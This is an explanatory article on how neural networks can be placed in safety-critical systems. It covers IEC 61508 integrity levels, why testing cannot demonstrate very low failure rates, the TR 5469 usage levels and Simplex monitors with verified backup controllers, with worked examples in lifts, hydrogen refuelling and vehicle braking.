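# Neural networks in safety-critical systems: designs that keep the whole system reliable, and where they can be used

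## Safety-critical systems, neural networks and the meaning of reliability

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, nuclear reactor shutdown systems, lifts and gas boilers. For decades, engineers have run such systems with software that people write line by line and then inspect. Many now want to add deep neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, because networks can do things that hand-written rules do badly, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. Nobody can currently show that a large network fails as rarely as a safety-critical system must. However, engineers can sometimes show that the whole system fails that rarely, if its other parts limit the effects of the network's errors.

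### The vocabulary of safety

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes, such as a passenger lift moving with its doors open or descending too fast. A *safety function* is meant to prevent or end a hazard. In a lift, interlocks cut the power while a door is open, and a governor clamps the car to its rails if it goes too fast. Both stop the car, which puts the lift in a *safe state*, a condition that the system can enter and stay in without causing harm. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and approved the system, such as a maximum load. A safe state may be safe only within this domain. For example, a stationary car with people inside is not safe in a burning building.

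If a neural network assigns elevator cars to calls, a bad assignment makes people wait longer. The network cannot start a car with the doors open, because the interlocks do not depend on it.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions. An overview of the standard by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and distinguishes what a safety function must do from how dependably it must do it. Engineers must specify both for every safety function. In the overview's example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and must cut the risk by a factor of 150.

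The overview also distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and other degradation, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, software or maintenance. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which faulty specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents. A neural network's errors are mostly systematic, because a network whose weights no longer change will normally misclassify the same image every time.

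### Safety, reliability and availability

Safety means that no unacceptable harm occurs. Reliability is the chance that the system keeps doing its job without interruption for a stated time, and availability is the share of time in which it is ready to do that job. A lift that never leaves the ground floor is very safe but has almost no availability. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly distinguishes a safe failure, such as a faulty train that comes to a halt, from an unsafe one, such as a crash.

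Adding a network "without loss of reliability" therefore takes more than preventing accidents. The rate of harm must stay within its target. The network and its *guards* (components outside the network that check its behaviour and can block, correct or override it) must not interrupt the job more often than is acceptable for the service. After an interruption, the system must resume work soon enough. These demands conflict, because a more sensitive guard catches more errors but also makes more *spurious interventions*, in which it stops the lift when nothing is wrong.

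A separate safety function turns a neural network's safety problems into reliability problems. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) explains that unexpected behaviour by the network then tends to trigger the safety function, resulting in a lost service instead of an accident. Reliability problems usually require much less rigorous evidence than safety problems. This approach requires a safe state that the system can go to. An airliner in flight cannot stop, so losing its flight controls is itself a hazard, and their reliability is part of the aircraft's safety.

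### How rare failures must be

IEC 61508 has four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The standard rates a safety function that acts only occasionally, like the pressure valve, by its *probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. It rates a function in frequent or continuous use by dangerous failures per hour. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the bands, along with the amount of failure-free operation that an annex to the standard associates with each band at 95% confidence.

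| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 | 3 billion |

For a function that acts on demand, the bands correspond directly to how much less often accidents happen. If a plant would have a fatal accident every 10 years without protection, a SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to one every 800 years. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve, so "a SIL 3 neural network" is at best shorthand for a network that is part of a SIL 3 function.

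The current edition dates from 2010. The draft of its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps separate target tables for the two modes and adds a clarification about artificial intelligence to the scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US guidance for civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents as about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred system failures that could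 be catastrophic, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to each failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. Approval also requires that no single failure can lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

Cars have no equally settled target. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the US rate of a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles and consider a tenfold improvement, which they put at around 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour at 30 mph (multiplying the figures gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸). They think the public may insist on a car 100 or even 1,000 times safer than a human driver, which would make the target about as strict as the aviation figure, or stricter.

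### How a neural network gets its behaviour, and how it fails

A programmer writing conventional safety software turns each requirement in a specification into instructions, which an inspector can trace back to that requirement. Nobody writes a neural network's rules this way. A deep network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds the products and passes a result to the next layer. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network fits the examples. Its developers hope that it will also give right answers for inputs that were not in its training examples.

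How far that hope holds is a question of probability. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error of a classifying network N as

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

where f(x) is the correct answer for input x, the bracketed term is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, and O(x) is the probability that x turns up in service. The sum is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Because O(x) is in it, the same network with the same weights has one failure probability in Arizona sunshine and another in Norwegian snow. Part of G comes from training that missed the best available weights, and part from the limits of the network's design. A third part remains however good the training: if two people label the same image differently, the data contain no single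 right answer to learn.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) work out what such errors mean for a self-driving car. Networks do badly on inputs unlike their training data, so a car may fail to detect an object in conditions that the training images did not cover. They are also sensitive to small changes that a person would ignore or barely notice. In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network classify it as empty road. Networks can also assign high confidence to absurd outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, so a designer cannot rely on the network's own confidence score to flag errors. Because the weights are opaque, developers may also be unable to find a failure mode before it appears on the road.

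These failures stem from the lack of a complete specification. The pressure valve can be specified in one sentence, but no one has managed to write a sentence that picks out every image containing a pedestrian. The training examples have to serve as the specification instead, and Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan "data is the new specification". Any case missing from the examples is therefore also missing from the specification.

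Conventional software also contains mistakes, but engineers can sometimes argue that a small, carefully checked program has no faults left. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could argue this for a network doing a real-world task, because its failures are too easy to find.

### Why testing cannot close the gap

If inspection cannot establish a network's reliability, testers can run it for a long time and count its failures. A system that fails at a constant rate of p per hour has a probability of e^(−pt) of running for t hours without failure. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than p, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−pt) = 0.05 gives t = (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test must last 3 billion hours, which would take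 about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. The last two columns of the table apply this rule at the strict end of each band.

Butler and Finelli made the argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, long before anyone proposed deep networks for aircraft. They took a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, and calculated that 10,000 copies would need 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also found that testing faster than real time helps a great deal when a system rarely receives inputs. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time is 16 days. But a flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second, so this method saves no time.

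The limit is therefore most restrictive for functions that act continuously. For functions that act on demand, an ordinary test programme can achieve the 3,000 failure-free demands needed for SIL 2. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even a claim of 10⁻³ requires tests drawn at random from real operating conditions and a trustworthy way to judge each answer.

Daniels and Tudor object to this approach altogether. They argue that software does not wear out and that past success predicts little when conditions change. For example, a program with a leap-year bug can run for four years without failing, then fail on 29 February. The usual reply is that the software's response to an input may be fixed, but when the input that triggers the fault will arrive is still uncertain. This reply seems sound for a network in an open environment, but it does not resolve their practical objection that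 test results hold only for the version tested. Retraining produces a new version, and testing must start again unless the developers can justify carrying over the old evidence.

Aircraft makers meet the one-in-a-billion figure by examining the design until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain, then using statistical methods to combine that belief with a feasible amount of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby think this method can't yet be used for neural networks, because nobody understands the inner workings of a trained network well enough.

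### "Safe AI" or "safe use of AI"

One response is to improve the network until it deserves trust, through better training data, tests with hostile inputs, mathematical verification and measures of uncertainty. The other is to assume that the network may do anything and to build the rest of the system so that no harm follows. Winther and Fredriksen call these "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", while Bloomfield and Rushby call them the "trustworthiness" and "dependability" perspectives. All four authors favour the second approach.

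Winther and Fredriksen argue mainly that people rarely want a neural network to improve safety. They want smoother driving or a more efficient plant, and conventional safety functions can often handle the hazards. Reactors have separate trip systems, and railway signals go to "stop" when they detect a fault. Requiring the network itself to be safe would restrict developers to weaker kinds of network and lose much of the benefit. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a network could run a car's cruise control while radar or lidar (laser ranging) with simple rules prevents collisions. Their other example is less persuasive because it keeps the car in its lane with a cable that would have to be installed under the road surface. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, calling the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and telling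 developers to "start engineering systems that Use AI Safely".

The best argument for working on the network itself is that a guard may also need a neural network to detect danger. A thermometer can detect that a reactor core is too hot, but no comparably simple sensor can detect that a shape at the kerb is a child about to step into the road. A guard that uses a second network for this has the same weakness as the network it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems it is difficult to build guards that do not rely on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. Winther and Fredriksen likewise accept that a network may be the only realistic option in autonomous driving. They add that a guard which checks each output limits what the network can achieve, because it will reject any output it does not recognise as acceptable, including those that are better than a conventional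 program's.

The network's own error rate also matters for an engineering reason. The guard has to catch every serious error, and no guard works every time, so a network that errs ten times as often needs a guard that fails one-tenth as often to keep the system equally reliable. Bensalem and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse the whole system and the network separately, then connect the two results.

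The positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves describe a spectrum of how much designers' safety arguments rely on the network behaving well. The argument doesn't need to rely on this at all if simple sensors can detect every serious hazard and the system can reach a safe state in time. For a car in city traffic, simple sensors cannot detect every serious hazard, and an airliner over the ocean cannot reach a safe state in time. Designers of these systems therefore have to justify at least some trust in a network if they give it a task that no conventional component can check or take over.

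## Deciding what the network is allowed to affect

The first design decision is which task to give the network, because this determines how much the system's safety depends on the network's outputs. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the safety consultancy Adelard advised Britain's nuclear regulator that engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component by itself, and will mostly have to justify the system around it.

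### From a list of hazards to a place for the network

A designer can choose the task in four steps:

1. State the benefit that the network should bring, and list the hazards of the system without it.
2. For each hazard, ask whether any output of the network could cause it, and whether any output could stop or delay the measure that prevents it.
3. If either answer is yes, give the network a different task, limit what its output can do, or leave that decision to a conventional component.
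4. Go through the list again with the changed design, which may have hazards of its own.

In step 2 the designer works backwards from the hazard. Engineers often work forwards instead, listing how each component can fail and following the consequences. Adelard explains that this is difficult with AI because the requirements for an AI component are usually too general to define exactly what counts as a failure. It is safer to assume that the network may produce any output its connections allow, including one that is late, missing or stuck. The output may also swing back and forth, because a network can overreact to noise in its input.

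Limiting the network's output makes the analysis much shorter. If a network can only set one valve between 20% and 60% open, the designer has to consider a valve that is too far open, too far closed or moving too much. A network that plans sequences of actions across several machines can go wrong in far more ways. Adelard recommends that researchers develop assurance methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy.

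The network that assigns lift cars to calls cannot move a car with open doors, but it could send a full car to a floor that is on fire. The designer therefore lets the fire alarm override the network and send every car to the exit floor.

Suppose the owner also wants a camera and a second network to close the doors sooner when nobody is coming. An error could close the doors on a passenger. If infrared beams across the doorway still reopen the doors, the error causes a delay of a few seconds. If the owner removes the beams because the camera seems to do the job better, the network becomes part of a safety function, even though its weights haven't changed.

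Sometimes step 3 leads to a design without a network. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission point out that engineering standards call for the simplest suitable technology, and that AI may complicate a simple system for no good reason. They sort proposed uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. If a failure would be serious, it matters a lot whether anyone has time to check the output. Engineers can review an AI's maintenance plan for a safety system before they carry it out, but they cannot review each command from an AI that controls a reactor. Either that AI must be right or something more robust must deal with its errors.

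Sometimes the best place for a network is close to the hazard. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. An AI system doing this work might damage the cabinet, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published a scheme for describing such placements in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted the text unchanged. A successor, TS 22440, is still in preparation. The comment period on the draft of its third part, *Examples of application*, closed in April 2026.

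TR 5469 first assigns a usage level, which depends on where the AI is in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that decides when to stop a factory press |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, where it cannot make decisions automatically | A network that looks for faults in the system's own equipment |
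| B1 | Only in the development of a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Only in the development of a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to write diagnostic software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network that changes how often the safety function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network confined to a sealed-off software compartment |

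The examples for A2, C and D follow TR 5469, and the others are illustrations. The labels do not strictly rank danger, because a diagnostic network at level A2 may be critical if engineers rely on it to discover that a shutdown valve has stopped working. Level C also includes AI that provides extra protection, as long as the risk would still be acceptable if the AI failed. Under level C, a designer can therefore keep the original safety function, add a network as a further safeguard, and give the network no credit in the risk calculation.

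The second part of the scheme is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can show that the component has the properties safety requires.

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the component. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer set by hand would usually qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
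- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

One product can contain components of different classes. The software library that does a network's arithmetic can be class I, because engineers can inspect it like any other program. According to TR 5469, the deep learning model that runs on it is more likely to be class II or III.

The usage level and the component's class together determine which methods apply. Existing standards cover a class I component at any level. For a class II component at levels A1 to C, designers use the risk-reduction concepts in those standards and add requirements that depend on the level, which may include extra testing or a design that limits the component's effects. TR 5469 gives no method for a class III component at levels A1 to C, because no suitable set of methods had been identified when it was published. At level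 D, existing standards are sufficient for a component of any class, since the safety function does not depend on it. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

A simple calculation illustrates the case against putting a large network at level A1. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, note that 99% accuracy counts as excellent for ordinary AI. If a network made every decision in a safety function and was right on 99% of real demands, its probability of failure on demand would be 10⁻², which is at the strict end of SIL 1 before counting any sensor or valve failures.

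The designers of a class III network can use a recognised method only if they can justify level D. This gives them a strong reason to claim level D, so an assessor should examine the claim closely. At level D, the network must be outside the safety function and have no effect on it. A network that is outside the safety function but affects how often the function has to act is at level C.

### Two ways to upgrade an existing control system

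Many networks will be installed in plants and machines that already have a working control system. Winther and Fredriksen compare two such upgrades, which differ in what kept the system safe before the upgrade.

In the first scenario, the plant has ordinary control logic and an independent safety function, as nuclear power plants do. The control logic works well enough that it rarely triggers the safety function. The engineers add a network and a *monitor*, the part of a guard that determines whether the network may keep acting. In each cycle of reading the sensors and commanding the equipment, the monitor selects either the network or the old control logic to run the next cycle. It bases this selection on the state of the plant, not on the network's individual outputs, so the network can issue unusual commands as long as the plant stays within its normal bounds.

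If the network performs badly, the old logic takes over. If it takes over too late, the safety function stops the plant. Network errors therefore affect reliability more than safety. In the new safety argument, the engineers have to show that neither the network nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function. Winther and Fredriksen expect this to be manageable because the engineers have already made the same argument for the old control logic. They add that the network could even keep learning while running the plant.

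In the second scenario there is no separate safety function. The old control logic both runs the process and keeps it safe. The engineers again add a network and a monitor, and the old logic becomes the *backup controller*, a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the network. Now the monitor and the old logic must provide safety between them, and the engineers have to support three claims:

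1. The monitor can detect that the system is outside its defined bounds and transfer control to the old logic before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the network nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail to keep the system safe.

For the first two claims, Winther and Fredriksen suggest evidence from control theory, such as control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a system within a safe region. The evidence for the first claim must account for the time needed to detect a problem and respond. Suppose a tank overflows at a depth of 5 metres and the network can raise the level by at most 1 centimetre per second. If detection takes 1 second and closing the inlet valve takes 20, the level could rise by 21 centimetres before the flow stops, so the monitor's limit must be 4.79 metres or lower.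 In a process that changes much faster, the margin might take up most of the useful range, or the switch might come too late wherever the engineers set the limit. Winther and Fredriksen regard the speed of the process as the key question for the second scenario.

The second claim needs more evidence than the old logic's service record, even if that logic has run the plant safely for 20 years. During those years it dealt mainly with states that its own commands had produced. The network may leave the tank nearly full and filling at the maximum rate when the monitor transfers control, a state the old logic would never have allowed. The engineers therefore also need a proof, or tests, covering every state in which the monitor might transfer control.

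Evidence for the third claim concerns the connections between components. For example, the engineers might show that the network cannot write to the old logic's memory, use up its processor time or keep controlling the valves after the switch. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers regularly make this kind of argument for safety functions, although it isn't trivial.

They prefer the first scenario but consider the second viable for many processes. The preference is sensible because a mistake in the monitor usually leads to an unnecessary shutdown in the first scenario, but can lead directly to an accident in the second.

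### More frequent demands on the safety function

Winther and Fredriksen write that in the first scenario safety stays as it was before the upgrade. This is true only if the safety function does not have to act more often. For a function that acts on demand,

accident rate = rate of demands × probability of failure on demand

The plant in the earlier SIL 1 example, with one demand every 10 years, had an accident every 800 years on average. If a new network causes a demand every two and a half years, the plant will average one accident every 200 years, even though the safety function is as good as before. If demands become more frequent than once a year, the engineers must instead meet the IEC 61508 target for dangerous failures per hour.

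The monitor in the first scenario should prevent this by returning control to the old logic early enough. Safety as well as reliability therefore depends partly on the monitor, and the engineers need evidence that it keeps the rate of demands within the old limit. Winther and Fredriksen would allow the network to keep learning in service in this scenario, but under TR 5469 a network that can change the rate of demands is at level C, where its weights must stay fixed. The designer could resolve the conflict by showing that the monitor limits the demands whatever the network learns, but this would be hard to show.

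A network can have this effect without any connection to the controls. The three nuclear regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbines and recommends which jobs to drop. With less maintenance, the turbines might shut down unexpectedly more often. Some of those shutdowns would also shut down the reactor, placing a demand on its safety systems each time. The question in step 2 therefore has to cover what people will do with the AI's output, as well as what the AI can switch on and off.

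### A worked example: hydrogen leaks during refuelling

A network can also reduce the demands on a safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system designed to do this for bunkering, the transfer of fuel from the shore to a ship's tank. Hydrogen leaks easily and is flammable at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. If a sensor in the room where the pipe meets the tank detects 4%, an emergency shutdown stops the pumps and closes the valves. The shutdown is costly and disruptive, and it is the last barrier before a possible explosion.

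Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed simulation of the gas takes hours. Flehmig and colleagues therefore want to give operators a forecast within seconds, so they can slow the transfer or turn on ventilation before the gas reaches 4%. During the first 10 seconds of a leak, their system uses seven small neural networks to estimate the leak rate from 29 sensors and averages their estimates. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, then uses the estimated rate to forecast the concentration at any point in the room.

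The leak-rate estimates had an average error of 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of up to about 1.3 grams per second. When given the true leak rate, the second stage predicted the hydrogen concentration with an average error of about 1.8 percentage points. In real use it would have only the networks' estimate, and with that its average error was 2.5 points. Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.8 points with the sensors' own accuracy of about 1 point, but an error of 2.5 points is more than half the difference between clean air and a flammable mixture, which starts at 4% hydrogen. The networks also severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had few examples, so the forecasts tend to be too low when the leak is most dangerous.

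For this reason the emergency shutdown has to stay independent. Flehmig and colleagues also accept that trained models cannot achieve the very low failure rates that a safety function needs. In their design, conventional logic closes the valves at 4% whatever the forecast is, and the AI can only advise the operators. The AI does receive copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings, so a fault that made those sensors read too low would give both systems wrong data at once, which is a *common-cause failure*. The shutdown would work no worse than it would without the AI, but engineers could not count the forecast as a second layer of protection against that fault.

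Nobody has tested the system aboard a ship. The data came from 32 tests in a channel 5.8 metres long: 22 physical releases of hydrogen and 10 computer simulations, six of which repeated physical releases. A real tank room would probably contain fans and obstructions, and Flehmig and colleagues say the models would need retraining for it. They have not yet built the components meant to reject faulty sensor data and unfamiliar inputs, and they describe the results as a proof of concept.

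Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D, which they present as their own interpretation of TR 5469. Level C seems to fit better, because they built the system to make emergency shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469 gives a change in the rate of demands as its example of level C. At level C, the models could not keep learning in service, and there would be no recognised method if an assessor put the networks in class III.

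The forecast could also change what operators do in ways that trigger the emergency shutdown more often. Without it, an operator who saw the readings climb might slow the transfer at once. With a forecast that the gas will level off at 3%, the same operator might wait, and if the forecast was too low, the shutdown would have to act. Adelard warns of such overreliance even when an AI system provides only information or advice, and also of the opposite effect, in which frequent false alarms teach operators to ignore a real one. Flehmig and colleagues recommend training operators to act cautiously when a forecast is uncertain. They tested their models on recorded and simulated leaks, without operators, so they have not yet shown that a control room with the forecast would need the emergency shutdown less often.

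## Handing control to a verified backup

When a system has no separate safety function, engineers usually combine the network, monitor and backup controller in a Simplex architecture. The network controls the system most of the time. The monitor checks at short intervals whether the backup could still bring the system to safety, and a switch connects either the network or the backup to the motors, brakes or valves. Engineers call this *runtime assurance* because safety comes from checking and intervening during operation instead of proving the network safe beforehand.

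### From software upgrades to neural networks

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s to make software upgrades less risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager did not want the change, because the last attempt to modify the control software had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

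Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote would not have helped. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third. Sha and colleagues call this the "upgrade paradox". They solved it by letting the new software run the plant while the plant stayed within safe limits, with a trusted controller ready to take over. In their demonstration, a personal computer kept an upright pendulum under control while audience members put bugs of their choice into the control software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process in semiconductor manufacturing.

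A neural network can take the place of the new software, because Simplex requires no assumptions about how the main controller works. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that a monitor can check whether a complex controller's command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise, even though it often cannot determine whether the command is correct. The monitor rejects any command that fails this check. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Those laws had been in service for more than 25 years, and the normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions they can handle.

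### The recoverable set and the switching rule

The state of a system is the list of quantities that determine what it can do next, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The *recoverable set*, R, contains every state from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set that meets two conditions:

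1. No state in R is unsafe.
2. If the system is in R and the backup is in control, the next state is also in R.

Many states outside R look harmless. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 5 metres away is still undamaged, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

It is not enough for the monitor to confirm that the present state is in R, because the network will keep acting until the next check and the backup needs time to take effect. Let T be the sum of those two times. Let Reach(x, T) be every state that the system could be in within time T of a measured state x, allowing for sensor error, outside disturbances and any command the network can issue. The network may keep control only if

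Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

so that every reachable state is recoverable. If this holds at one check and fails at the next, the backup still takes over from a state in R. The network's behaviour does not matter to this argument, but the argument fails if the engineers have R, T or the sensor error wrong.

Phan and colleagues use a less strict version that checks only the command the network has just proposed. The monitor simulates one time step with that command and switches to the backup if the result is outside R. This allows the network to operate closer to the limit, but the monitor must receive every command before it takes effect, and the equipment must respond as simulated.

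### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

A vehicle is moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s². Up to 0.3 seconds may pass before the brakes act, and during that time the network may accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s². The distance sensor may be wrong by 0.5 metres. The braking distance at the present speed is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, but the monitor has to allow for more than this:

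- During the delay the vehicle travels 10 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 3.135 metres.
- Its speed rises to 10 + 3 × 0.3 = 10.9 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 10.9²/(2 × 5) = 11.88 metres.
- The sensor error adds 0.5 metres.

The total is about 15.5 metres. If the monitor waited until the sensor read 10 metres, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 7.4 m/s.

If the network were guaranteed to hold a steady speed during the delay, the monitor could wait until 13.5 metres. The braking figure matters more. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at 23.4 metres. If the limit stayed at 15.5 metres, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at almost 7 m/s even though every component worked as designed.

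### Finding the recoverable set

A short formula describes R for a braking vehicle. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers calculate a smaller set that provably lies inside R.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which MIT's online textbook *Underactuated Robotics* introduces as a generalisation of energy. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it can never climb higher than its release point. Engineers look for a function V(x) of the system's state x that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else and always falling while the backup is in control. They then choose a level c low enough that every state with V(x) ≤ c is safe. The backup keeps the system in this region, because V would have to rise for the system to leave. A common choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a table of numbers the engineers calculate. This makes the region an ellipsoid, a stretched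 sphere, and the monitor only has to multiply and add a few numbers to check whether a state is inside it.

The other main method is reachability analysis. A program takes a small block of starting states, calculates every state the system could pass through under the backup, and accepts the block if all the states are safe and the system ends in a region already known to be stable. The accepted blocks can form an irregular shape that fits R more closely than an ellipsoid. The method needs far more computation, and its errors build up because the program has to enclose each result in a simple shape. If a square turns by 45 degrees and the program encloses it in an upright square, the new square has twice the area. After a few steps like this, the calculated region may include unsafe states that the system could never reach.

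Both methods have to err towards a set that is too small, since a set that is too large would let the monitor switch too late. But a smaller set reduces performance. If the designer of the braking vehicle assumes a wet road, the monitor switches to the backup 8 metres earlier than necessary on dry days. In heavy traffic, the backup might then be driving most of the time.

### Returning control to the network

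The original Simplex designs left the main controller disabled until a person re-enabled it. This is safe, but a single error could leave the backup in control for the rest of the journey. Returning control automatically can cause *chattering*, in which the backup brings the system just inside the limit, the network takes over and pushes it out again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Chattering wears out equipment and can make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

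The usual remedy is to return control to the network only when the system is well inside the limit, much as a thermostat turns a heater on and off at different temperatures. In a simulated rover that Phan and colleagues built, when the rover was at full speed, the backup took over if an obstacle would come within 0.41 metres at the next step. The network regained control only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which guaranteed that it would run for several steps before the backup could intervene again. Another of their methods simulates the network's behaviour some time ahead and returns control if that behaviour would not trigger the monitor. The choice of method affects performance more than safety, because the monitor keeps checking at every step after the network regains control.

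The handover can also jolt the system. When upgrading software, Sha and colleagues had the new controller calculate commands but didn't use them until its output had settled. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the switch with a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. Averages are harder to verify because two sensible commands can cancel out. If the network steers left around a post and the backup steers right, the averaged command can send the vehicle straight into it. A safety filter can also avoid an abrupt handover by making a small correction to the network's command.

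### The pendulum and rover experiments

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two physical systems on this design for experiments first released in 2025 and reported in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). Each system ran the network and the safety components on one chip, with software to keep them separate.

The first system was a pendulum balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. It was controlled by a tiny network with 769 adjustable numbers, and a conventional linear controller served as the backup. Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov ellipsoid with an index that runs from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control when it fell below 0.1, which is about a third of the way from the centre to the edge because the index depends on the square of the error. When someone pushed the pendulum hard,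 the network drove it towards falling, and the backup took over, kept it upright and later returned control.

The monitor also switched to the backup if the network's output was late. A new command was due every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured outputs took 3.976 milliseconds, only 24 microseconds within the limit. Missing the deadline would have triggered a handover rather than caused a fall.

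The monitor checked only the present state. It skipped the full switching rule's prediction of the next state, which Nesti and colleagues acknowledge is necessary to guarantee stability. They left the prediction out to save computing time, reasoning that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. When they varied the pendulum model's parameters by 5%, they found no state on the ellipsoid's edge from which the backup failed. This makes the shortcut plausible, but they did not show that the margin outside the ellipsoid was always larger than the distance the pendulum could move between checks.

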